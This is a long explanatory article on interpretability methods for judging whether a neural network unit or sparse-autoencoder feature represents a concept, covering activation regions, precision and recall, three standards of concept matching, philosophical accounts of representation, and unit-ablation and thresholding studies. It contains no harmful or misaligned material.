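# How to judge whether a neural network unit tightly encloses a concept

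## Units, concepts and activation regions

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a trained neural network carry which information, and how the network turns them into an output. Much of this work involves naming the network's parts. A researcher notices that one neuron of an image classifier responds to pictures of snow, or that one learned feature of a language model responds to Hebrew script, and writes that the part "represents" snow or Hebrew. In its weak form, this claim means that the part responds to every example of the concept, whatever else it responds to. In its strict form, it means that the part responds to the concept and to nothing else, even on inputs unlike any that people have collected. To test either form, a researcher needs a part with a yes-or-no output, a concept with definite limits, and a count of the cases where the output doesn't match the concept.

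### Neurons, channels, directions and features

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. With inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gives a sum of −3.018 for the same inputs, so ReLU sets its activation to 0.

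The word "neuron" is ambiguous in convolutional networks, which process images. In these networks, a learned filter slides across the whole picture and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Some researchers call the filter a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in its map.

The tests below don't depend on that dispute, because they need only a part of the network that yields one number per input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. Neurons, channels, directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons) and features of a sparse autoencoder all qualify. Their study excludes attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, because these are larger parts without a single activation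 value.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simple network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. It takes in x, the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for, say, one word of a text. It computes a score for every feature in a large dictionary, sets most of the scores to zero, and rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction per surviving feature, each in proportion to its activation. Training favours an accurate copy of x from few active features. The score of a single feature is

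z = w·x + b

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of x; w·x is the sum of the products, as in the neuron above; and b is a learned constant, the bias. Features are computed in the same way as ordinary neurons, but differ in their number and in the pressure to keep most of them at zero.

Two figures summarize an SAE: its dictionary width (the number of features) and its L0 (the mean number of features active on an input). In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 language models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets from 10 to 150. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes. At a width of 64,000 and an L0 of 50, fewer than one feature in a thousand is active on a typical input. A feature in such a dictionary is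 inactive nearly all the time, which is part of why it is tempting to name it.

### From an activation to a region

An activation is a number, but "is this snow?" is a yes-or-no question. A threshold converts the number into a yes or no. The unit fires on an input when its activation exceeds the threshold.

Researchers set the threshold in different ways. For a ReLU unit, zero is the natural choice, since the function outputs zero for any input below it. JumpReLU SAEs, the type that McDougall and colleagues mainly used, have a separate positive threshold for each feature, learned along with the weights. Network Dissection, a method that Feucht and Bau describe for image models, counts a filter as active only in the top 1% of its activations. This rule fixes in advance how often the filter counts as active. If trees fill 5% of the image area in a collection, the filter can mark at most a fifth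 of the tree area, however well it tracks trees.

Once the threshold is set, a unit's activation region is the set of all possible inputs on which it fires. The term comes from Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a preprint from the University of Washington. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, use the neuroscience term "receptive field" for the same thing, with the threshold at zero. The network's weights and the threshold determine the region. It includes inputs that nobody has collected, and a dataset shows only the part of it where the data lie.

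The activation region of a ReLU feature is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose x has two entries, and the feature has weights of 1 and 2 and a bias of −3. The feature fires when x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 3. The graph of x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 is a straight line, and the feature fires everywhere on one side of it. For example, it fires at (2, 2), where the score is 3, but not at (1, 0.5), where the score is −1. With three entries the boundary is a plane, and with the thousands of entries in a real model it is a hyperplane, which is also flat.

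Under this formula, raising the threshold shifts the boundary without bending it, so no choice of threshold changes the shape of the feature's region. The region also extends without limit beyond the boundary. In the example, the feature's score at (200, 200) is 597, about 200 times its score at (2, 2), even if no real input lies nearby. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs are built on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others.

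The boundary is flat in activation space but not in the space of sentences or pictures, because the layers that produce x transform the original input nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues treat the two spaces as equivalent, relying on a 2025 result by Nikolaou and co-workers that a language model's mapping from text to activations is invertible, so a text can be recovered from its activations. Invertibility keeps different texts distinct in activation space, but it does not guarantee that every point there, such as (200, 200), corresponds to a possible text.

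### Top-K features and their rivals

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) popularised another design for language models, the Top-K SAE, which keeps the K highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. This lets the trainer choose L0 directly, whereas in the ReLU design the trainer sets a penalty on the total activation and finds out afterwards what L0 it produces. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the Top-K design to train a dictionary of 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4.

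A positive score is no longer enough for a feature to fire, since the score must also be among the K highest. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single number x as input, three features (A, B and C), and K = 2. Feature A has a score of 1 everywhere, B has x + 2, and C has 2 − x.

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A and C |
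| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | A and B |

Under ReLU, A would fire on every input, but under Top-K it does not fire between −1 and 1, because both competing units score above 1 there. Its Top-K region therefore has two pieces separated by a gap, so it is not convex. Convexity matters once several units work together. In higher dimensions, Hindupur and colleagues describe the region of a Top-K feature as a union of hyperpyramids, which are flat-sided wedges that fan out from a point.

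Compared with the half-space that the same score would give under ReLU, competition can remove inputs unrelated to the concept, but it can also remove genuine examples. It also makes it impossible to work out where a Top-K feature fires from that feature's weights alone. In the example, the gap in A's region comes entirely from B and C.

### The concept as a set, and the two ways to miss it

Here, a human concept is the set of inputs to which a label applies, so "snow" is the set of all images that show snow. Platonists, or realists, instead treat a concept as an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances. Zhang and colleagues prefer the set definition because researchers already check their interpretations against examples and can compare two sets member by member.

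Defining a concept as a set of inputs requires someone to decide borderline cases, such as whether slush counts as snow. Oikarinen and colleagues handle disagreement among human raters by recording the fraction who find the concept in an input and rounding it to 0 or 1 at a threshold of one half. This gives a clearly defined set but hides how much the raters disagreed about borderline inputs.

The set of inputs on which a unit fires can differ from the set that shows the concept in two ways. A false positive is an input on which the unit fires although the concept is absent, and a false negative is an input that shows the concept but on which the unit does not fire. For example, if 20 of 200 inputs show the concept and the unit fires on 25 inputs, including 15 of those 20, it has 10 false positives and 5 false negatives.

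| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 15 | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Unit silent | 5 (false negatives) | 170 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the concept that the unit fires on, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It also equals twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, which is 30/45, or 0.67. F1 reaches 1 only when there are no errors of either kind, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

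Judging how well a concept fits a unit requires both precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires on the dogs and the cat. For the concept "animal", the unit's precision is perfect, since everything it fires on is an animal, but its recall is 0.5. For "dog", its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.67, while for "pet" both are perfect.

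Oikarinen et al. and Gao et al. treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will fire, which swaps precision and recall relative to the convention above, where the unit predicts the concept. For example, Gao et al. show a feature with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. In the convention above, that feature has a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.97. F1 is the same in both conventions.

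### Units with several meanings

Many units fire on inputs that seem unrelated. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates across semantically unrelated contexts. A monosemantic unit activates in only one kind of context. Feucht and Bau report that Wes Gurnee and co-workers found both kinds in language models: middle-layer neurons that respond to a single property, such as being Python code, and early-layer neurons that fire on assorted rare word sequences. Researchers train SAEs largely in the hope of separating such mixtures into cleaner features.

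A polysemantic unit can have high recall but poor precision for each of its concepts. If a unit fires on all 20 pictures of cats and all 30 pictures of cars in a collection, and on nothing else, its recall for "cat" is 1 and its precision is 0.40.

A unit that responds to both cats and cars may still represent a single concept. Zhang and colleagues discuss such a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 argument that it detects a shape cats and cars share. On that reading, the neuron has one coherent concept that ordinary language has no word for. Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude that whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts one checks it against.

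### What each error costs

McDougall and colleagues hope that SAEs will help with practical jobs such as detecting hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour. If someone uses a unit to detect made-up answers, a false negative lets a fabrication through unflagged, and a false positive makes them spend time checking a sound answer. If they use the unit to identify what the model is processing, a false positive adds a concept that was never there to their account, and a false negative can lead them to think a concept is absent when it is present.

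A unit with high recall on a small test set can still raise mostly false alarms in use if the concept is rare. The unit in the example above fires wrongly on 10 of the 180 inputs that lack the concept, about 5.6%. Suppose it has the same error rates on 100,000 new inputs, of which only 100 show the concept. It would detect 75 of those 100 and raise 5,550 false alarms, so only one in 75 alarms would be real.

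## What it means for a unit to represent a concept

Zhang and colleagues define a weak, a middle and a strict standard for the claim that a unit represents a concept, each harder to meet than the one before. A unit meets the middle standard if it makes no mistakes on inputs like those already collected. These standards are one group's proposal, and some philosophers hold that no match between two sets, however close, is enough for representation.

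### Three standards

Let C be the concept and θ (theta) the activation region of a unit. The set C \ θ contains the false negatives, and θ \ C contains the false positives. Together they form the symmetric difference C Δ θ, which contains all inputs on which the unit's activation does not match the label.

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of these sets with two probability distributions. The data distribution μ (mu) puts all its weight on inputs of the kind observed. The ambient distribution ν (nu) spreads its weight over the whole input space, including regions without data. In the earlier example of 200 labelled inputs, the unit missed 5 examples and raised 10 false alarms. If μ weights each input equally, μ(C \ θ) is 5/200, or 0.025, and μ(C Δ θ) is 15/200, or 0.075.

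| Standard | Name in the preprint | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | Concept detection | μ(C \ θ) = 0 |
| Separation | Concept separation | μ(C Δ θ) = 0 |
| Tight enclosure | Concept approximation | ν(C Δ θ) = 0 |

If a unit falls short of separation or tight enclosure, its error is the quantity on the left of the equation. These are the revised definitions. In the June 2026 version of the preprint, the exclusion condition instead required the units that the researcher had not selected to be inactive outside the concept.

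Covering a concept is easy, because a unit that fires on every input covers every concept. One unit can therefore cover many concepts, and many units can cover the same one. Separation also penalizes false alarms, where the unit fires on inputs outside the concept, but only for the kind of data observed. Tight enclosure extends the penalty to inputs that nobody has seen. All three standards also apply to a combined unit, which is active only when all its members are, so its region θ is the overlap of their regions.

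### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. The concept is the interval from 0 to 1, and all other data lie between 3 and 4. Let μ be uniform on these two intervals, so each has weight 0.5, and let ν be uniform from −5 to 5, so any interval of length 1 in that range has weight 0.1.

| The unit fires on | Missed examples, μ(C \ θ) | Error on the data, μ(C Δ θ) | Error in the whole space, ν(C Δ θ) |
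|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers below 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Numbers below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Numbers between −0.1 and 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The unit that fires below 5 covers the concept but also fires on all the other data. The unit that fires below 2 makes no mistake on the data, so it separates the concept, but it also fires on everything from −5 to 0 and from 1 to 2, a total length of 6. Its boundary could lie anywhere between 1 and 3 without changing its response to any observed input. The data therefore do not determine which of these boundaries the unit has, although the error in the whole space varies from 0.5 to 0.7 depending on the boundary.

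No single unit of the form wx + b can enclose the concept, because the region where it fires is unbounded in one direction. The third row of the table therefore uses two units, one that fires above −0.1 and another that fires below 1.1. Their separate errors over the whole space are 0.41 and 0.51. Combined, they fire only between −0.1 and 1.1, and the error drops to 0.02.

The last row shows that a ν error can be misleading by itself. A unit that never fires has an error of only 0.1, because the concept takes up only a tenth of the space, while the unit that separates the data perfectly has an error of 0.6. If ν ran from −50 to 50 instead, the error of the unit that never fires would be 0.01. A low ν error is therefore meaningful only if the unit also covers the concept, and the size of the error depends on the choice of ν. The problem gets worse as the data take up a smaller share of the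 space, since a unit can then fail on every real example with almost no increase in its ν error.

### Choosing a standard

Covering is enough for a first filter, where a person or a second system checks whatever the unit flags and the main worry is missing a case. Even then, the unit must leave enough inputs unflagged for the filter to save work. Separation suits sorting new inputs that resemble the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for such tasks, including classification.

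They reserve tight enclosure for discovery, where a model picks out a category that its users do not yet know. A biologist who takes a feature of a protein model as evidence for an unnamed class of proteins needs to know where the class ends, and a region that extends indefinitely into empty space does not show this. An alarm on a deployed model also needs something close to tight enclosure, at least over the inputs users might send, because some of these will be unlike anything in the test set.

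The stricter standard also requires a fuller definition of the label, because someone must decide what counts as snow even in pictures that no camera has taken.

Writers use the phrase "concept detection" in several senses. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean covering. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses it for any method that finds concepts in a network's hidden layers, however good or poor the match. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, call a unit an object detector based on intersection over union (IoU), the area where the unit and the concept overlap divided by the total area they fill together. Their list of detectors leaves out units with an IoU below 4%. If the unit and the concept fill equal areas, a unit with an IoU of 4% marks only about 8% of the concept, which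 is far short of covering it.

### Information and use

Suppose a unit tightly encloses the concept of snow, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Removing it would not change the network's outputs. The unit would meet the strictest of the three standards, yet it could not explain anything the network does.

Cases like this motivate a rival account. Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation", whereas philosophers of cognitive science use the word for something that helps to explain how a system performs a task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out how to test for representation in the philosophers' sense. In the systems she considers, the lower layers turn an input s into a list of activations h(s), and the upper layers turn h(s) into an output. On her account, the activations represent a property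 Z, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers disagree about the details.

The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. Harding tests it with a probe, a classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. The criterion holds if some probe has a low enough average loss on inputs kept out of its training. The justification comes from mutual information,

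I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees that the remaining uncertainty is low and, for a given H(Z), that the mutual information is high.

A unit can carry information about a concept without firing on exactly the concept's examples. The unit on the line that fires below 5 fires on all the data, so we can't tell from its firing alone which stretch an input came from. But if its score is 5 − x, the score lies between 4 and 5 on the concept and between 1 and 2 on the other data, so a probe that receives the score could separate the two perfectly. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 would also separate them, since the unit would then fire only below 2. A unit that fires on every input except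 those with snow also carries full information about whether snow is present.

The use criterion requires the system to use this information for its task. To test this, a researcher reduces the information h(s) carries about the property, leaves the rest of h(s) unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. It is hard both to reduce that information and to leave the rest unchanged.

The difficulty in reducing the information is that researchers do not know how the upper layers extract it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins. An intervention a counts as removing information only if it makes every successful and plausible probe g less certain:

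H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

She suggests that a plausible probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should do as well. She leaves the full list of conditions open.

Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same activations carry many properties at once. Harding gives the example of BERT, an early language model from Google, filling in the missing verb in "The man with the children ... at us". To choose "waves" over "wave", the model may need information about both which nouns are plural and which noun is the subject. An intervention meant to remove the information about plurals could also damage the information about the subject. If the model then chose the wrong verb, that would be poor evidence that it had been using the information about plurals.

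The remaining criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about an input. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her hypothetical example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the word is a noun.

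*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time. If activations represent a property only relative to judging grammar, for example, the claim does not extend to the model's other tasks and explains less. The set-based standards do not depend on a task, although separation does depend on the data that μ describes.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a simpler account. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on the concept's instances and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would leave the network unable to add.

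A defender of set matching can reply that what a unit fires on is a separate question from what the network does with it, and for some purposes only the match matters. For example, an SAE feature used to flag made-up answers works equally well whether or not the model depends on the same information. The language model runs without the SAE, so a feature affects the output only if someone edits the activations along its direction. But a match is not enough to show that a model gave an answer because it represented something. That is a causal claim, and a unit can match a concept perfectly without having any effects.

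### Removing units from a network

Bau and colleagues tested how much an image classifier relies on its units. They used VGG-16, which another team had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and studied the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. To remove a unit, they forced its output to zero without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on images kept out of training.

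Accuracy for a single class here means telling that class from all the others in a balanced test, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results for "ski resort":

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | — |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
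| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, although they make up less than 1% of the layer. Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy for ski resorts by 9–10%. The pattern was similar for other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most important to each class, accuracy for that class fell to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6%.

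The right-hand column helps to explain why such units had seemed unimportant in earlier work. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing units selective for one class does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Overall accuracy is insensitive to damage concentrated in one class. Without the 20 key units, the network was close to guessing about ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell by less than one percentage point.

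Freiesleben, writing mostly about the earlier work from this group, finds the evidence weak on both of his conditions. On coactivation, he notes that even the best units shown in the original 2017 study of Network Dissection had an IoU of at most 30%, and that the study gave no reason for its 4% threshold. Only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit, while in one network 37 units matched "airplane". These criticisms have merit, but IoU can also be low because the concept regions used as the reference are inaccurate. The 2020 study took its regions from image segmentation software with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Its airplane unit had an IoU of 9.0%, yet with a suitable threshold the same unit distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

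On functional role, Freiesleben reports that removing units in the 2018 study lowered class performance by about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. The ski resort figures make this doubtful, because a group of units can matter far more than any one of them. He also cites Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised networks during training for having units that specialise in one class and found that performance could even improve. This is good evidence that a network can manage without specialised units, but a network that has developed them may still depend on them.

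The removal experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "the network represents snow". Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the class. Separately, they found that one of the top-ranked units matched snow. Setting a unit to zero also removes everything else the unit carries, which is Harding's difficulty about leaving the rest unchanged. If the snow unit also responded to overcast skies, losing that response might explain part of the drop in accuracy.

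The same study includes a more direct test, on a network that generates pictures of churches. The researchers removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never to trees or sky. These units plainly affect what the network draws, but nearly half of the tree area survived the removal of the tree units, so those units do not fully meet Freiesleben's demand that removal should destroy the concept's role. In a similar network that generates kitchens, a unit that matched windows was often inactive when the picture contained large windows, which suggests that other units can draw them too.

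### Is a stray firing a mistake?

A unit might fire on snow and occasionally on white sand. One researcher could conclude that it represents snow and count its responses to sand as errors, while another could conclude that it represents "snow or white sand" and count no errors. Both descriptions fit the same record of firings.

Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised it against theories in which a thought means whatever reliably causes it. In his example, someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Under such a theory, the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person is right. This makes it hard to explain how any thought could be false.

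A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises a related objection to accounts of representation based on mutual information. A state misrepresents only if it is wrong by its own standard, not just by an interpreter's. Measures of information provide no such standard. A language model that outputs a falsehood may still be predicting the next word well, which is what its developers trained it to do.

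The set-based reply is to fix the concept before counting the errors. If C is snow, the firings on sand belong to θ \ C and count as errors, but if C is "snow or white sand", they don't. Each result is the distance from the same region to a different set, so the two results cannot contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

This keeps the measurements consistent, but it leaves Fodor's question open. The symmetric difference is the same whichever set comes first, so the formula gives no reason to correct the unit rather than the label. Every unit also perfectly matches its own activation region, even if no word describes that region. In this framework, calling a firing an error means only that it disagrees with a label somebody proposed, but someone debugging a network usually wants to know whether the network itself went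 wrong.

Harding's answer depends less on the choice of label. An activation misrepresents an input if the upper layers, working in their usual way, process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. This typically makes the output worse, as measured by performance on the task. In a case that fits this account, Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled it a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active at places where the picture shows none of these things. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units that changed most were the ones most important to the true class and the false one.

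The bed unit's response can be called a mistake here because it disagrees with the word "bed" and also because it accompanies a shift in the output towards "bedroom", which is the wrong answer to the task. If the unit fired on a picture of sand and the output did not shift, the case for calling it a mistake would be much weaker. Whether the response is a mistake still depends on a human choice, because Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network.

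Fodor's solution was to look for a one-way dependence. Cows on dark nights cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, and horses would still cause them if cows never did. Similarly, we would need to know whether the unit fires on sand only because it learned to fire on snow. In principle, one could retrain the network without snow and see whether a unit for sand still appears, though it would be hard to tell which unit in the new network corresponded to the old one.

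People who accept that activations can be wrong still disagree about which stray firings count as errors. Harding notes that an error can arise because the lower layers malfunction, or because the inputs have changed while the layers work as before. Some theories count both as misrepresentation, but followers of the philosopher Karen Neander usually deny that the second kind qualifies. Tight enclosure penalises firings far from any data, including some that Neander's followers might not count as errors. For example, the unit on the line that fires below 2 would fire at −4, where training did nothing to prevent it. That firing is a false positive under ν, but on Neander's kind of view it may show only that someone is using the unit outside the conditions it was trained in. A person who relies on the unit as an alarm will want to know about such firings on either view.

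*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion altogether. Harding expects correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a task, as with an alarm for a rare danger. The detector with one real alarm in 75 could be worth having if each false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss and a missed case does great harm. A high share of false positives is therefore evidence against tight enclosure, but it doesn't show that the unit isn't useful to the system.

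### Two concepts with the same examples

Data also cannot distinguish between two concepts that apply to exactly the same examples. Freiesleben describes how this affects testing with concept activation vectors. In this method, the researcher collects pictures with and without a concept, fits a linear classifier that separates their activations in one layer, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. If the concept is "basketball" and the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction might stand for orange instead.

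Räz uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the things it applies to, and its meaning. Methods that find concepts in a network work from a limited set of examples, which is only part of the extension, and many meanings fit any such set. For example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. Räz links this to W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at examples never settles exactly what a word refers to.

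In the set framework, the problem has a precise form. For any two concepts C₁ and C₂ and any unit with region θ, the two errors satisfy

|μ(C₁ Δ θ) − μ(C₂ Δ θ)| ≤ μ(C₁ Δ C₂)

because an input can count as an error for one concept and not for the other only if the concepts disagree about it. If two concepts agree on all the data, the right-hand side is zero, and every unit has the same error for both. If they disagree on 2% of the data, no unit's errors can differ by more than 0.02. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, since μ stays the same.

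On the line, "basketball" is again the stretch from 0 to 1, and "orange" is the stretch from 0 to 2. There are no data between 1 and 2, so the two concepts agree on everything observed. The pair that fires between −0.1 and 1.1 therefore separates both with zero error. In the whole space, its error is 0.02 for "basketball" and 0.1 for "orange", because it doesn't fire between 1.1 and 2. Tight enclosure can therefore distinguish concepts that happen to share their examples. To do this in practice, the researcher shows the unit an orange traffic cone and a blue basketball.

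That reply works only for alternatives that somebody thinks of. Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a limited list may be the best of a bad lot. Network Dissection gives each unit the closest label from a fixed list (1,825 concepts in the 2020 study), which may not include the right description. Testing a unit on blue basketballs rules out "orange" but not "round thing with curved black lines". Räz recommends checking whether methods with different weaknesses identify the same concept, and building artificial datasets that also label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. Both steps can shorten the list of alternatives, but neither guarantees that the list includes the true concept.

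Some pairs of concepts apply to all the same inputs. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" pick out the same set of pictures. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set, so they count these as one concept, and a unit that represents one also represents the other. This is enough to predict when the unit will fire, but it leaves out how the network recognizes the triangle, which could matter to someone studying how the network works. One network might compare lengths and another might compare angles. A researcher could not tell which from pictures alone and would have to intervene on the earlier layers, for instance by disabling the units that respond to angles and checking whether the triangle unit still fires.

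## Scoring a unit on labelled data

A unit separates a concept when it makes no errors on data of the kind observed. To measure how close a real unit comes to this, a researcher chooses labelled inputs, a threshold and a way to turn error counts into a score. Each choice can change the conclusion, and several popular scores barely change when a plainly wrong label replaces the right one.

### The labelled set

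Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of about 60,000 pictures with pixel-by-pixel labels for over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. *Network Dissection* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from this list.

Labels can apply to pixels, words or whole inputs. A whole-picture label tests only whether the unit responds when a picture contains an airplane, while pixel labels also test whether it responds in the right place. This may partly explain why Bau and colleagues' airplane unit did much better on whole pictures than its low IoU on pixels suggested.

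Incomplete labels make correct firings look like errors. If a street scene contains a lamp that nobody marked, a lamp unit's response to it counts as a false positive. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, found the object labels in ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, too incomplete for their purposes and paid online workers to fill the gaps in 1,050 images. The problem is worse when researchers make their positive examples with an image generator. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the prompt labels only the generated pictures, and the ordinary pictures used as negatives may show the concept too.

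A finite sample cannot prove that a unit separates a concept, even if every label is correct. If a unit misses a share p of the concept, the probability that it misses none of n random examples of the concept is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. So a unit that misses none of 60 examples could still have a true miss rate of 5%, and one that misses none of 300 could still have a rate of 1%. If the concept appears in one input in a hundred, finding 300 examples means labelling about 30,000 inputs.

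Choosing a unit and scoring it on the same data inflates its score, because the best of several hundred candidates ranks first partly by chance. *Net2Vec* (2018) avoids this by picking the best filter for each concept on one part of Broden and reporting its IoU on another. The original Network Dissection does not split the data this way.

### Where to set the threshold

Zero is the simplest threshold, but many units are slightly active on almost everything. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler studied 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. An automated method had given each neuron a label, and they tested the labels on pictures from Google Images, raising the threshold in steps from zero to 60% of the neuron's highest recorded activation. These are four of the neurons:

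| Neuron's label | Fires on pictures with the concept (above 0) | Fires on other pictures: above 0 | above 20% | above 40% | above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

With the threshold at zero, the "central reservation" neuron hardly distinguishes roads with a dividing strip from everything else. At a threshold of 60%, it rarely fires on pictures without a central reservation. However, the study gives the firing rate for pictures with one only at zero, so we can't tell how many of them the neuron misses at 60%.

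Network Dissection's rule of counting only the top activations sets the threshold T for unit k so that

P(aₖ > T) = 0.005

over every position in every picture. That is the top 0.5% of activations, half the share that Feucht and Bau give in their description. Because the rule limits how much of a common concept a unit can mark, it also limits the score. If the concept fills a share c of the image area and the unit marks a share q, the overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two and the union cannot be less than the larger. IoU is therefore at most the smaller share divided by the larger. With q at 0.005, a concept that fills 5% of the area cannot score above 0.1. One that fills more than 12.5% cannot reach 0.04, the level at which the method calls a unit a detector, and neither can one that fills less than 0.02%. A unit that traced the sky perfectly at a lower threshold could fail for this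 reason alone.

A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular unit is a detector.

A single threshold also treats weak and strong firings alike, although the strength may be informative. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, plotted activations on news articles about world affairs, sports, business and science. In many units, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. These distributions coincided in some units and were clearly separate in others. To suppress a concept, they intervened on activations within 2.5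 standard deviations of the concept's mean activation.

The same kind of range could replace a threshold. Suppose a unit's activations average 100 on sports articles and 140 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A threshold of 75 includes nearly all of both topics, while a range from 75 to 125 includes about 98.8% of the sports articles and only 6.7% of the business ones. Geometrically, a threshold selects a half-space, and a range selects a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. In the earlier example on a line, a unit with the score 5 − x and a range from 4 to 5 would enclose the concept exactly. In more dimensions, the slab is still unbounded in the directions parallel to its boundaries.

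### What the strongest activations hide

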